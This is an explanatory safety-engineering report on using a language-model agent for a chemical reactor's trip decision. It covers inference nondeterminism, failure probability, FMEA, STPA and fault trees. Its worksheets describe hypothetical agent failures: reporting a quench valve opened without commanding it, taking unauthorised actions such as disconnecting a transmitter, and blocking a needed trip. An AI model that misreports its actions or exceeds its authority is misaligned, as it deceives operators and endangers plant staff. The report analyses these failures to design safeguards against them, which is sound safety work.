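The randomness in sampling is easy to remove. Engineers can set the temperature to 0, so that the program always takes the token with the highest score, or fix the starting value of the pseudo-random number generator, so that it repeats the same draws. Setting the temperature to 0 has few drawbacks, although Hydari and Iqbal note that it can make the text repetitive.

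Even at a temperature of 0, outputs can vary, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the problem as current in November 2026. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: a computer that adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and the order in which its graphics processor adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the server therefore changes the last digits of the scores, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

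Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". After the engineers replaced the model's numerical routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

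This remedy slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that must be repeatable can cut the output of a shared server by 56%, because it forces the whole batch through the slower routines. The LLM-42 method avoids this by checking only the answers that must be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding, which adds filler to keep the computations in the same shape, and reports that this is faster than LLM-42 when every request must be repeatable. A plant owner with a dedicated server would care less about total output than about whether each answer still arrives well within two minutes.

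A dedicated server does not guarantee identical results, because software can also split a long prompt differently or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) tested the "deterministic" modes of two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four configurations produced identical scores in every comparison with one small model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with another. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token. Their own program, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support it with a machine-checked proof. It was slower than both programs' default modes and SGLang's deterministic modes, and it runs on only one graphics processor.

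The proof also holds only for a fixed combination of model, software and hardware. A reactor may run for 30 years, and replacing a failed graphics card with a newer type during that time could change the agent's decisions. Calculating with more digits is a simpler measure, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduces the variation without guaranteeing that it disappears.

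If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change the model or the equipment it runs on. Hydari and Iqbal point out that some suppliers let customers fix the starting value for sampling but promise only to try to make outputs repeatable. An owner can remove this source of variation by running a frozen copy of the model on site, but then has to maintain the servers and can choose only among models whose suppliers allow on-site copies.

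The last source is the timing and content of tool replies. For example, a pump's status normally arrives within a second, but the request may time out when the plant network is busy. The prompt then contains "no reply" instead of "stopped", and the model may decide differently. Engineers can record replies and play them back in tests, but not in service, where the agent must respond to the plant's current state. They can limit the effect by having the loop read every instrument at fixed times and substitute a defined value for any missing reply, but the agent can then no longer choose what to look up.

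Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest comparing runs only on the properties of the result that the next step uses. For the reactor, these are whether the feed valve closed, whether the quench valve opened and how long both took. Two runs in which the agent trips the reactor in time are equivalent even if it explains its decision differently. Mandl and colleagues also report an experiment by Dhage on agents in regulated tasks, in which restricting the agent to fixed states, forcing its choice of tool and checking its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when the software also checked the format of each plan before any tool call.

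### Repeatable errors

Even if the owner removes all the variation that can be removed, so that the agent gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same inputs, that answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that returns zero for every score, which is perfectly deterministic and useless. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments at a temperature of 0, and the agents still got stuck in loops and acted against their own refusals.

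Repeatability can make a particular error more frequent. Suppose that during a real loss of cooling, a log entry about a planned pump switch leads the model to give "wait" a probability of 0.6 and "trip" 0.4. An agent that samples from these probabilities fails in 60% of such cases, whereas an agent at a temperature of 0 fails in all of them. If the probabilities are reversed, the second agent never fails. Removing the randomness makes the agent always choose the more probable action, which helps only where that action is correct.

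Determinism still helps investigators replay an incident and test a correction against the exact inputs that caused it. But it doesn't show how the model will respond to inputs that are merely similar. No two losses of cooling produce the same temperatures, times and log entries, and a model that trips at 108.2 °C with one log entry may wait at 108.3 °C with another.

### The argument that every agent error is systematic

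The graphics processor that runs the model can wear out, and engineers can treat its random failures like those of any other hardware. The model's wrong decisions involve no degradation, so they must be systematic failures. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces the standard's exact definition, which requires that such a failure be "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and that only a change to the design, process or documents can eliminate it.

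An agent's errors fit the second half of this definition well. If the agent waits when it should trip the reactor, somebody has to change the model, the prompt, the tools or the way operators write the log.

An agent that samples its answers can still fail "in a deterministic way", though the words seem harder to apply to it, because its randomness comes from a program. Hydari and Iqbal show that the output is fully determined once the model, the text, the numerical environment and the state of the pseudo-random number generator are fixed. The same combination would produce the same error every time. On this view, a draw from the generator is another input, like a temperature reading.

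According to the IADC drilling glossary quoted earlier, a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 when certain conditions are met. This is true of the agent if those conditions include the state of its random number generator, the server's load and the timing of every reply. But if they include only what a plant engineer can observe, such as temperatures, alarms and log entries, the agent may fail in 60% of cases that look identical. The cause is in the design either way, but only someone with access to the hidden conditions could predict an individual failure.

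### The argument for a failure probability

Engineers had a similar dispute about conventional software long before language models. A faulty program fails every time it receives an input that exposes the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood argued in 2016 that software failures therefore form a random process to which probability applies. The randomness is in the inputs, and the program can be completely deterministic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes their argument in order to oppose it.

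The same reasoning covers an agent with one extra term. Let p(x) be the share of demands that present situation x, and let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails dangerously in that situation. Then:

probability of dangerous failure on a demand = Σₓ p(x) × f(x)

The shares p(x) are the operational profile, the distribution of situations in which the safety function will operate. For deterministic software, f(x) is either 0 or 1, provided x describes the inputs completely. The sum is then the share of demands that expose a fault. For an agent that samples, f(x) can also lie between 0 and 1.

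Suppose 3% of the reactor's demands occur while the log includes a planned pump switch, and the agent handles all other demands correctly. Using the figures from the previous example, the agent at a temperature of 0 fails on 3% of demands, and the sampling agent fails on 0.03 × 0.6, or 1.8%. Both figures exceed the SIL 2 limit of 1%. If the maintenance department then switches pumps more often and the share of such demands rises to 12%, the failure probabilities rise to 12% and 7.2%, even though the agent has not changed.

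So the two views are compatible. The definition of systematic failure concerns the cause of an error and what would remove it, while the probability concerns how often operation will expose that cause. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list message *Systematic and random error in systems*, systematic failures are hard to quantify accurately with statistics because the events leading to them "cannot easily be predicted". This supports the reading above, since it limits the accuracy of the probability without making it meaningless.

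### Conditions on the probability

Daniels and Tudor think the objection is fatal in most cases. Many reliability models assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, and Daniels and Tudor give examples in which it does not. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without an error and then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a counter that overflows could succeed 65,535 times and fail on the next run. They add that IEC 61508 accepts statistical techniques for software, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept failure rates derived from software levels.

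Both examples apply to the reactor agent. Its prompt may contain the date, and its memory changes from one episode to the next, so a long record of correct trips may not predict its response to the next demand. Freezing or clearing the memory removes the second problem, but changes in the plant or in how operators write can still affect the agent.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) supports the statistical approach, but only if the distribution of inputs in future use is identical, not just similar, to the one in the record. The paper describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs can switch on. If the old users never entered that combination and the new ones occasionally do, the software will fail in a way that nothing in its record indicated. A new phrase in the operator log could have the same effect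 on an agent, but in that case no developer put the mode there or knows that it exists.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect detection of failures. An assessor therefore can't count the agent's successes from its own reports, because a false report of completion would record a failure as a success. The assessor would have to count them from independent measurements of valve positions and times.

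Errors also tend to cluster. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, found that the inputs on which a program fails often form connected regions. Successive inputs in a real-time system are similar, so the chance of failure varies over time. During a loss of cooling, the agent might see 111, 112 and 113 °C within a few seconds, each time with the same misleading log entry. Suppose it has a 10% chance of misjudging the situation each time. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.1%. If the log entry causes all of them, it could be close to 10%. Asking the agent again is therefore much weaker protection than the 0.1% figure suggests.

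The hardware formula for PFDavg, in which the probability of failure rises between tests, does not apply to the agent's decisions either, because the agent's faults are present from the first day. Passing an annual test shows only that the agent handled the situation tested. A failure probability for the agent has to refer to a particular version, its settings and a stated operational profile.

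## How is FMEA extended to an agent, and what does it miss?

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They can do this for an agent layer too, and the resulting worksheet helps them decide which safeguards the reactor needs. But the scores that often accompany an FMEA are a poor guide to how often an agent will fail, and the method tends to miss accidents in which every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, is better at finding such accidents, though it gives no failure probabilities.

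### The steps of an FMEA

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces FMEA to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. Aerospace engineers refined it in the 1960s and used it on Apollo, and by the 1970s it had spread to civil aviation, cars and offshore oil. The worksheet has one row for each way a part can fail. For the reactor's quench valve, a team might fill in a row as follows:

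1. Item: the quench valve.
2. Failure mode: the valve stays shut when the controller commands it to open.
3. Cause: dried product on the valve seat.
4. Local effect: no cold liquid flows.
5. System effect: the runaway continues and the vessel may burst.
6. Detection: the annual test, or a switch that senses the valve's position.
7. Action: flush the valve every month.

The valve gets further rows for its other failure modes, such as opening without a command. A common variant called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis also rates each row by combining the severity of the effect with its probability. In Thomas's sample worksheet, a water valve that sticks closed has very high criticality despite its low probability, because the effect is catastrophic. Sticking open is more probable but only causes a false trip, so its criticality is low.

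For hardware, engineers can replace such ratings with failure rates. Suppose records of similar quench valves show 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. In 40% of these failures the valve sticks shut, in 40% it opens without a command, and in 20% it leaks slightly. Only sticking shut is dangerous, so engineers use a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour to calculate PFDavg.

A software FMEA has the same columns but no failure rates. Code does not wear out, and Thomas argues that it isn't feasible to predict the probability of a software error. Once engineers know of an error, it is better to correct it than to guess how often it will occur. The analysis is still useful because it makes them consider what would happen if a function returned a wrong value and design the rest of the system to handle it.

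An agent fits neither pattern well. Engineers know the model may misread a log entry, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a new prompt or more training may make the error rarer without eliminating it. The error's frequency therefore still matters, but engineers have no records of similar agents on similar reactors to estimate it from.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would have software teams do this analysis earlier. The 2010 edition places it in the requirements for functional safety assessment, but IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 moves it to those for architectural design and renames it "software failure analysis". The reactor's developers would then have to consider a late or missing answer while they can still easily add a timer, rather than when assessors are judging a finished design.

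However, the draft leaves AI to external guidance. An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists failure analysis as applicable to AI elements and says the analysis must also cover how engineers prepare the data. But the annex covers only class I technology, which could include the loop program but not the model.

### Extensions for learned software

One way TR 5469 extends FMEA is with a fault model, which reduces the many real causes of an element going wrong to a short list of faults. Engineers can find these faults with guide words, as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), where a team applies words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each flow or signal. For the status of the cooling pump, these words suggest no reply, a late reply and the status of a different pump. Applying the guide words to every input, output and stored note in the agent layer gives a complete list of faults, but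 only at the fault model's level of detail. For example, "misleading log entry" is a single fault, but it covers every misleading sentence an operator might write.

Engineers can also use a process FMEA to examine how the model was made, with steps of work as the items instead of parts. TR 5469 describes its use on offline training to find and remove sources of bias and limitation. For example, one step might be collecting records of past cooling failures, and a failure mode might be that all the records come from summer, when the cooling water is warmest. An FMEA of the finished agent would probably not reveal this gap. TR 5469 also mentions classification FMEA, a technique for perception systems that sort what they detect into classes.

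TR 5469 covers these methods in about a page and reports no trials. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an attempt to trace mistakes in a model's development through to their effects on system safety. This proved intractable in practice because training is so opaque and complex, so the analysis traced the mistakes only as far as intermediate properties of the model. The system-effect column in a process FMEA of training may therefore contain little more than guesses. The owner of a ready-made language model may not even have the training records to analyse.

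Other work applies FMEA to machine learning more broadly. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, that applies process FMEA to the development of machine learning for safety-critical uses. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), researchers carried out a standard FMEA on three parts of the development of text-to-image systems, taking 10 to 12 hours on each. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) contains a simplified FMEA of a clinical process with AI support. The analysts had no details of the model's robustness, so they assumed it was vulnerable and unreliable, which is a sensible starting point for an agent as well. These examples show that engineers can complete the worksheet for learned software, but not that the worksheet lists the right failures. Image generators and clinical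 software also differ greatly from an agent that commands valves.

AI-FMEA, which Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose, is the closest match to the reactor's problem. It sorts failures into four diagnostic levels:

- Level 1, technical components: the model, the data or the server fails, for example through a wrong prediction or a slow response.
- Level 2, the operational loop: the agent selects the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, retries without limit or asks for help too late, even if each output looks plausible.
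- Level 3, conduct: the agent does something that it has no authority to do.
- Level 4, network and governance: reliability suffers from the way several agents work together or from how people oversee them.

Pan and colleagues list typical causes, detectable signs, and engineering controls for 12 failure modes. The sign of stale memory, for instance, is that the agent reuses outdated entries, and the controls include letting entries expire and rejecting those that contradict other information.

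The levels are useful because one incident can involve several. If the reactor agent disconnects a healthy transmitter, its misreading of the signal is at level 1, the missing check before the action is at level 2, and the unauthorised disconnection is at level 3. A team that stopped at level 1 would try to improve the model and might overlook the simpler remedy of withdrawing the agent's permission to disconnect anything.

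Nobody has yet tested AI-FMEA on agents in service. The case studies by Pan and colleagues cover self-driving cars on Californian roads, an image classifier under attack, and simulated errors in perception software. They acknowledge that field records of agents are missing and that the effect of their recommended controls on reliability in service has not been quantified. Their summary table has no column for effects. A plant team would have to add one, because the effects depend on the plant.

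### Six rows for the reactor agent

The worksheet below applies the standard FMEA columns to the agent that would replace the fixed trip rule. All the details in the worksheet are assumptions. Each row assumes that the cooling has just failed, because most of these errors would do no immediate harm while the cooling works.

| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect | Detection | Action |
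|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, deciding | Wrongly inhibits the trip | A log entry about a planned pump switch leads it to expect the standby pump | The valves receive no command | Runaway; the vessel may burst | A timer in the safety controller finds low coolant flow and no trip after 60 seconds | Let the timer trip the reactor, and give the agent no means of stopping it |
| Model, reporting | Reports an open quench valve without having sent the command | The model can write a report without making a tool request | The log shows a completed trip, but the valve is shut | Operators see no reason to trip by hand; runaway | The valve's position switch contradicts the report | Have the loop program write the report from the switch signal |
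| Model, calling tools | Opens the neighbouring reactor's quench valve | The two valves have similar tag numbers | The wrong valve opens | Runaway here and a ruined batch next door | Position switches on both valves | Remove the agent's access to the other reactor |
| Memory | Relies on a note that the standby pump starts within 40 seconds | Notes never expire, and the pump is away for repair | The agent waits 40 seconds for nothing | The agent wastes a third of the two minutes and may trip too late | Automatic comparison of the note with maintenance records | Clear the memory after every episode |
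| Control loop and model server | Answers after 150 seconds | Repeated status requests on a busy server | Both valves receive correct commands too late | The quench can no longer stop the runaway | The same 60-second timer | Limit the number of rounds, and trip when the timer runs out |
| Tool that reads temperatures | Returns 0 °C for a transmitter that is offline | The program converts "n/a" to 0 | The model receives data showing a cold reactor | The agent does not trip; runaway | Comparison with the other two transmitters | Return "invalid", and count an invalid reading as high |

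The entries in the detection column rely only on a timer, switches, other transmitters and maintenance records, because the model's account of events may be false.

Detection also has to come early enough. If the valves need 20 seconds to move, the trip command must reach them within 100 seconds of the loss of cooling. The 60-second timer leaves a margin of 40 seconds, whereas an operator who checks the valve positions every five minutes would usually be too late. Even if the position switch reveals the false report, someone or something still has to open the valve.

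The timer is a simple safeguard that covers the rows for the inhibited trip and the late answer. It would also cover the false report and the wrong valve if it checked the actual valve positions instead of the agent's commands. The timer works whatever the reason for a wrong decision, which matters because nobody can list every reason. However, using it for more rows shifts more responsibility for the reactor's safety from the agent to conventional equipment.

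### Why the scores are weak evidence

Many FMEA teams rank their rows by a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor commonly gets a score from 1 to 10, with higher detection scores for failures that are harder to detect. The wrongly inhibited trip has a severity of 10. If the team scores detection at 5, the risk priority number is 100 with an occurrence score of 2 and 300 with an occurrence score of 6. The row's rank therefore depends on the occurrence score, for which the team has no data.

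The bug reports that Shah and colleagues classified cannot supply the missing data because they are counts, not rates. Pan and colleagues' figures for self-driving cars show how misleading such counts can be. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the data contain 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) for Waymo and 58 for Zoox. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

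Teams without data usually turn to expert judgement. Thomas reports that expert estimates are almost always overconfident and vary significantly between experts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes its severity ratings for agent failures as illustrative judgements, not validated risk scores, and the medical FMEA warns against using its scores as reference values.

Even a well-founded occurrence score would apply only to one version of the agent and one operational profile, so a new model or more frequent pump switches could invalidate it.

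Multiplying the scores is questionable too, because they only rank failures. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 does not necessarily happen three times as often as one with a score of 2. A burst vessel (10 × 2 × 5) can get the same risk priority number as a frequent nuisance alarm (2 × 10 × 5). The number may help a team decide which row to discuss first, but it cannot be converted into a PFDavg, and an assessor should not accept it as evidence that the agent meets a SIL 2 target.

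### Harm without a failed part

Thomas points out that FMEA considers only scenarios that start with a single failure and omits those that need several at once. Fault trees, covered in the next section, can combine failures, but they also miss accidents that happen when no part has failed.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect landing so that the software could shut the engines down. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The software engineers had also set this part of the program to start early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. INCOSE, a professional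 body for systems engineers, uses the same accident in its slides to distinguish safety from reliability, since a system can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable.

The reactor agent could cause harm in the same way. Suppose the owner adds an instruction to the agent's prompt not to trip while a standby pump is running, in order to save batches. The status tool reports "running" whenever the pump's motor turns, as its specification requires. During a planned pump switch, the maintenance procedure keeps the standby pump's outlet valve shut for the first three minutes. The main pump stops and the standby motor starts, but no water flows. The tool reports "running", so the agent waits as instructed. After two minutes, the quench can no longer stop the runaway.

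The FMEA worksheet has no row for this event, because the pump, the tool, the model and the technicians all did what they were supposed to do. The 60-second timer would catch it because it measures coolant flow, but the team added the timer for other reasons. A timer that relied on the pump's status would have missed the problem.

Agents are especially exposed to such accidents because they combine tools in ways that their developers did not plan. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a conflicting meeting and emails colleagues the reason. The calendar and email tools both worked correctly, and the harm came from passing information from one to the other.

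FMEA allows a careful team to list the prompt as an item and "instruction unsafe in some plant states" as a failure mode, and guide words might even suggest this. However, the team would need some reason to suspect the instruction, and a worksheet organised around failed parts does not provide one.

### Four ways to get the trip wrong

STPA attributes accidents to inadequate control, and treats failed parts as only one cause of it. Leveson (2026), an MIT professor who developed the theory behind STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that process plants need to adopt this view. In her view, HAZOP, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rely on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

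The analysis has four steps, which would look like this for the reactor:

1. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here, the loss is injury to people, and the hazard is an uncooled reactor that passes the point at which the quench can stop the runaway. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: the reactor must reach its safe state before that point.
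2. The team draws the control structure. The agent layer commands the feed and quench valves and receives temperatures, alarms and log entries as feedback. Operators can trip the reactor by hand, and they also write the log. The owner controls the prompt, and the maintenance department decides when to switch pumps.
3. For each command, the team looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands or missing commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
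4. The team works out why each unsafe control action might occur, and why the plant might not carry out a safe one.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the command "trip the reactor". In this example, two neighbouring reactors share a quench tank that holds enough for only one of them.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible reason | Resulting constraint |
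|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not trip the reactor although coolant flow has stopped | The pump's status describes its motor, not the flow | The agent must receive the measured flow, and pump status alone must never delay a trip |
| Provided | The agent trips a healthy reactor and empties the shared tank just before the other reactor needs it | The prompt treats every unnecessary trip as harmless | The tank must hold enough for both reactors |
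| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent opens the quench valve but closes the feed valve a minute later | It waits to see the effect of one command before it sends the next | A single command must operate both valves |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent closes the quench valve as soon as the temperature dips | It takes a brief drop for success | The agent must have no means of ending a trip |

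In the "not provided" row, the team finds the shut outlet valve because step 4 requires them to ask what feedback could make the agent wait. The "provided" row corrects an assumption in the earlier analysis. An FMEA of a single reactor would probably classify an unnecessary trip as safe, but with a shared tank, the same trip can remove the other reactor's protection.

Step 4 often leads to the controller's process model, its picture of the current state of the plant. Thomas says that conventional software usually stores this picture in variables, which engineers can read and check. In a language model, the process model depends on the prompt text and the weights, and engineers can readily inspect only the text. They can confirm that the agent received the correct coolant flow reading, but not that it drew the right conclusion from it.

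The constraints can go straight into the safety requirements specification. This is an advantage because specification was the largest source of failures in the British study of control system incidents described earlier.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, their method, STPA, found all the scenarios that FMEA, fault trees and other traditional methods had found, along with many others, and took far less time and money. They are advocates of the method, not neutral judges, and for details they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. *Beyond the ML Model*, which used both FMEA and STPA, reports 10 to 12 hours per part for each, so STPA brought no obvious time saving in that case.

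### Published uses on systems with language models

Doshi and colleagues take STPA furthest towards a working safeguard for an agent. They adapt its steps to derive requirements for the calendar agent, then turn these into exact rules about which data may flow where and in which order the agent may call its tools. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against these rules, which can block a flow, require it, allow it without asking the user, or allow it only if the user confirms. For the reactor, one rule could block the agent from disconnecting a transmitter, and another could require the loop to read the valve's position after every quench command.

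Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic and checking them automatically. The checker quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none among all sequences up to a set length when they were present. This result applies to a mathematical model of the agent, and software to enforce the rules in real agents was still only planned. Such rules also cannot make the agent recognise a loss of cooling. The researchers accept that safety-critical settings may call for agents with very limited autonomy, or for no agents at all.

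*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The researchers identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model generated the hazards within minutes for less than two dollars, including some the researchers would not otherwise have expected, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. People still have to decide which hazards matter, and the researchers designed safeguards for only three of the 50.

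An owner who used a language model to draft the reactor's hazard analysis would also have to consider how the tool could go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to study coding agents inside a generic AI company. It sets FMEA aside as less suited to risks that arise from interactions between components. It finds that a delay in monitoring or intervention can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective, which also applies to the reactor. It also cautions that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and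 find different hazards. For a SIL 2 function, this is a good reason to have a second team repeat at least part of the analysis.

None of these systems controls a hazardous industrial process, so they show that STPA can be applied to language models but not how well it would work for a trip decision.

### The missing probabilities

STPA does not produce failure probabilities. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) states that it does not focus on failures or the likelihood of risks. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. Analysts list an unsafe control action regardless of how often the context that makes it unsafe arises.

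Supporters of STPA do not regard this as a defect. *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees* (Leveson, 2024) calls the risk assessment in MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, "impossible". Thomas argues that any probability between 0% and 100% that a requirement is flawed only expresses a lack of knowledge, and that engineers should find out whether it is flawed. This is sound advice for the instruction about the standby pump, which the owner can examine and correct. It helps less with the model's misreadings, because some will remain after engineers have corrected every known fault, and these will affect some share of the demands on the reactor.

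Carlucci and colleagues have a more practical reason for avoiding numbers. They found no past catastrophic losses of control over AI systems to count, no established way to divide the path to one into measurable steps, and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. The reactor's owner is in a somewhat better position, because the demand is well defined and engineers can simulate it repeatedly.

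The owner also cannot avoid the question, because a SIL 2 target is a number. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes a compromise that uses the effectiveness of the safeguards in place of probability. This could help a manager compare two designs. But a rating such as "highly effective" could describe a safety function that fails on one demand in 500 or one that fails on one in 50, which is twice the SIL 2 limit.

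## How is a fault tree built when one branch is an agent?

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that can cause it, whereas an FMEA starts with a single failed part. The tree also combines the parts' failure probabilities into one figure for the whole safety function, which the owner can compare with the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. Engineers can include an agent in the tree, but whether the reactor still meets its target then depends largely on the agent's authority. A vote among several agents helps less than a simple calculation suggests.

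### Events, gates and cut sets

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces fault tree analysis to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the method was first applied on a large scale in the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of catastrophic nuclear accidents.

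The top event is the failure the engineers want to explain, and basic events are the failures they don't break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all inputs occur. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, the output of an AND gate has probability a × b, and the output of an OR gate has probability a + b − a × b.

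A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. Jahanian analyses a safety function with two separate paths for detecting a hazard and two valves, either of which can contain it. Its fault tree has seven minimal cut sets. Six pair a failure in one detection path with a failure in the other, and the seventh is the failure of both valves. The function fails with a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the valves account for 95% of this, so an engineer improving the function would start with them.

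To get such a total, engineers multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and then combine the results. The simplest way to combine them is the rare-event approximation, which adds them up and ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together:

probability of top event ≈ sum of the probabilities of all minimal cut sets

The sum can only overestimate the true value, and the error is small when the probabilities are small.

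### The reactor tree

For the existing design with the fixed trip rule, the tree could look like this. All the probabilities are assumptions.

- Top event: the reactor does not reach its safe state in time after a loss of cooling. An OR gate connects it to four basic events:
  - the temperature transmitters do not reveal the rise (0.002)
  - the safety controller does not act on their readings (0.0001)
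  - the feed valve does not close (0.002)
  - the quench valve does not open (0.002)

Each basic event is a minimal cut set by itself, because the function needs every part. The probabilities of the basic events sum to 0.0061, and the exact formula gives 0.00609.

The valves account for two thirds of the total even though the assumed figures are hard to meet. A valve with the hidden failure rate used earlier, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, reaches 0.002 only if staff test it about every twelve weeks. Testing it once a year gives the 0.0088 calculated earlier, which would use up almost all of the probability of failure allowed for the whole function.

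If the agent takes over the trip decision, the tree gets a fifth basic event, which is the agent layer failing to command both valves in time. The controller stays in the tree because it passes the command to the valves. The target leaves just under 0.0039 for the agent, or about one dangerous failure in 256 demands.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts a neural network into the fault tree of an aircraft braking system, where it has to recognise "No Entry" signs during taxiing. Pai calls this a departure from convention, because aviation practice limits fault trees to hardware failures and leaves out errors in conventional software. Like the agent, the network can be included because it has a failure probability for a stated operational profile.

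Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the agent's branch. The 34 fault types that Shah and colleagues found in agent software could all become basic events, but nobody has failure rates for them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises dividing a system only down to component failures for which data can be obtained. For the agent, that suggests using a few events that engineers can measure separately. They might allow 0.0004 for failures of the server hardware, 0.0005 for answers that arrive too late and 0.003 for wrong decisions.

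Jackson and colleagues object that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can list the failure modes in advance. They consider this a poor fit for language models, whose workings are opaque and whose errors can be hard to notice. The objection is weaker for the reactor than for the societal risks they study, because "no complete trip in time" covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. However, engineers then cannot calculate the agent's figure from smaller parts and have to get it from tests of the whole agent layer.

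### The agent's authority determines the gate

Suppose the agent fails dangerously on 2% of demands. If it decides whether to trip, its failure alone is enough to cause the top event, so the failure is an input to the OR gate. The total rises from 0.0061 to 0.0261, which is in the SIL 1 range. With one loss of cooling every ten years, the expected interval between runaways falls from about 1,600 years to about 380.

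The result is the same if the owner keeps the fixed rule but lets the agent block a trip that it considers unnecessary. This arrangement may look like redundancy because two systems examine each demand. But a trip now requires the rule to detect the problem and the agent to let the command through, so a failure of either one prevents it. (The calculation assumes that the agent wrongly blocks 2% of necessary trips.)

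An AND gate applies if the agent can add a trip but cannot block or delay the conventional one. Suppose the agent has its own flow meter and its own connection to the valves. Detection then fails only if both the conventional path (probability 0.0021) and the agent (0.02) fail. Multiplying these gives 0.00004, and adding the valves brings the total to about 0.0040. Even if the agent failed on every demand, the total would be 0.0061, as before. The owner can therefore meet the SIL 2 figure without claiming credit for the agent.

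| Agent's role | Gate | Failure probability of the function | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | None | 0.0061 | SIL 2 |
| Decides the trip or can block it | OR | 0.0261 | SIL 1 |
| Can only add a trip, with its own instruments | AND | 0.0040 | SIL 2 |
| Can only add a trip, but depends on the same transmitters | AND with the controller only | 0.0060 | SIL 2 |

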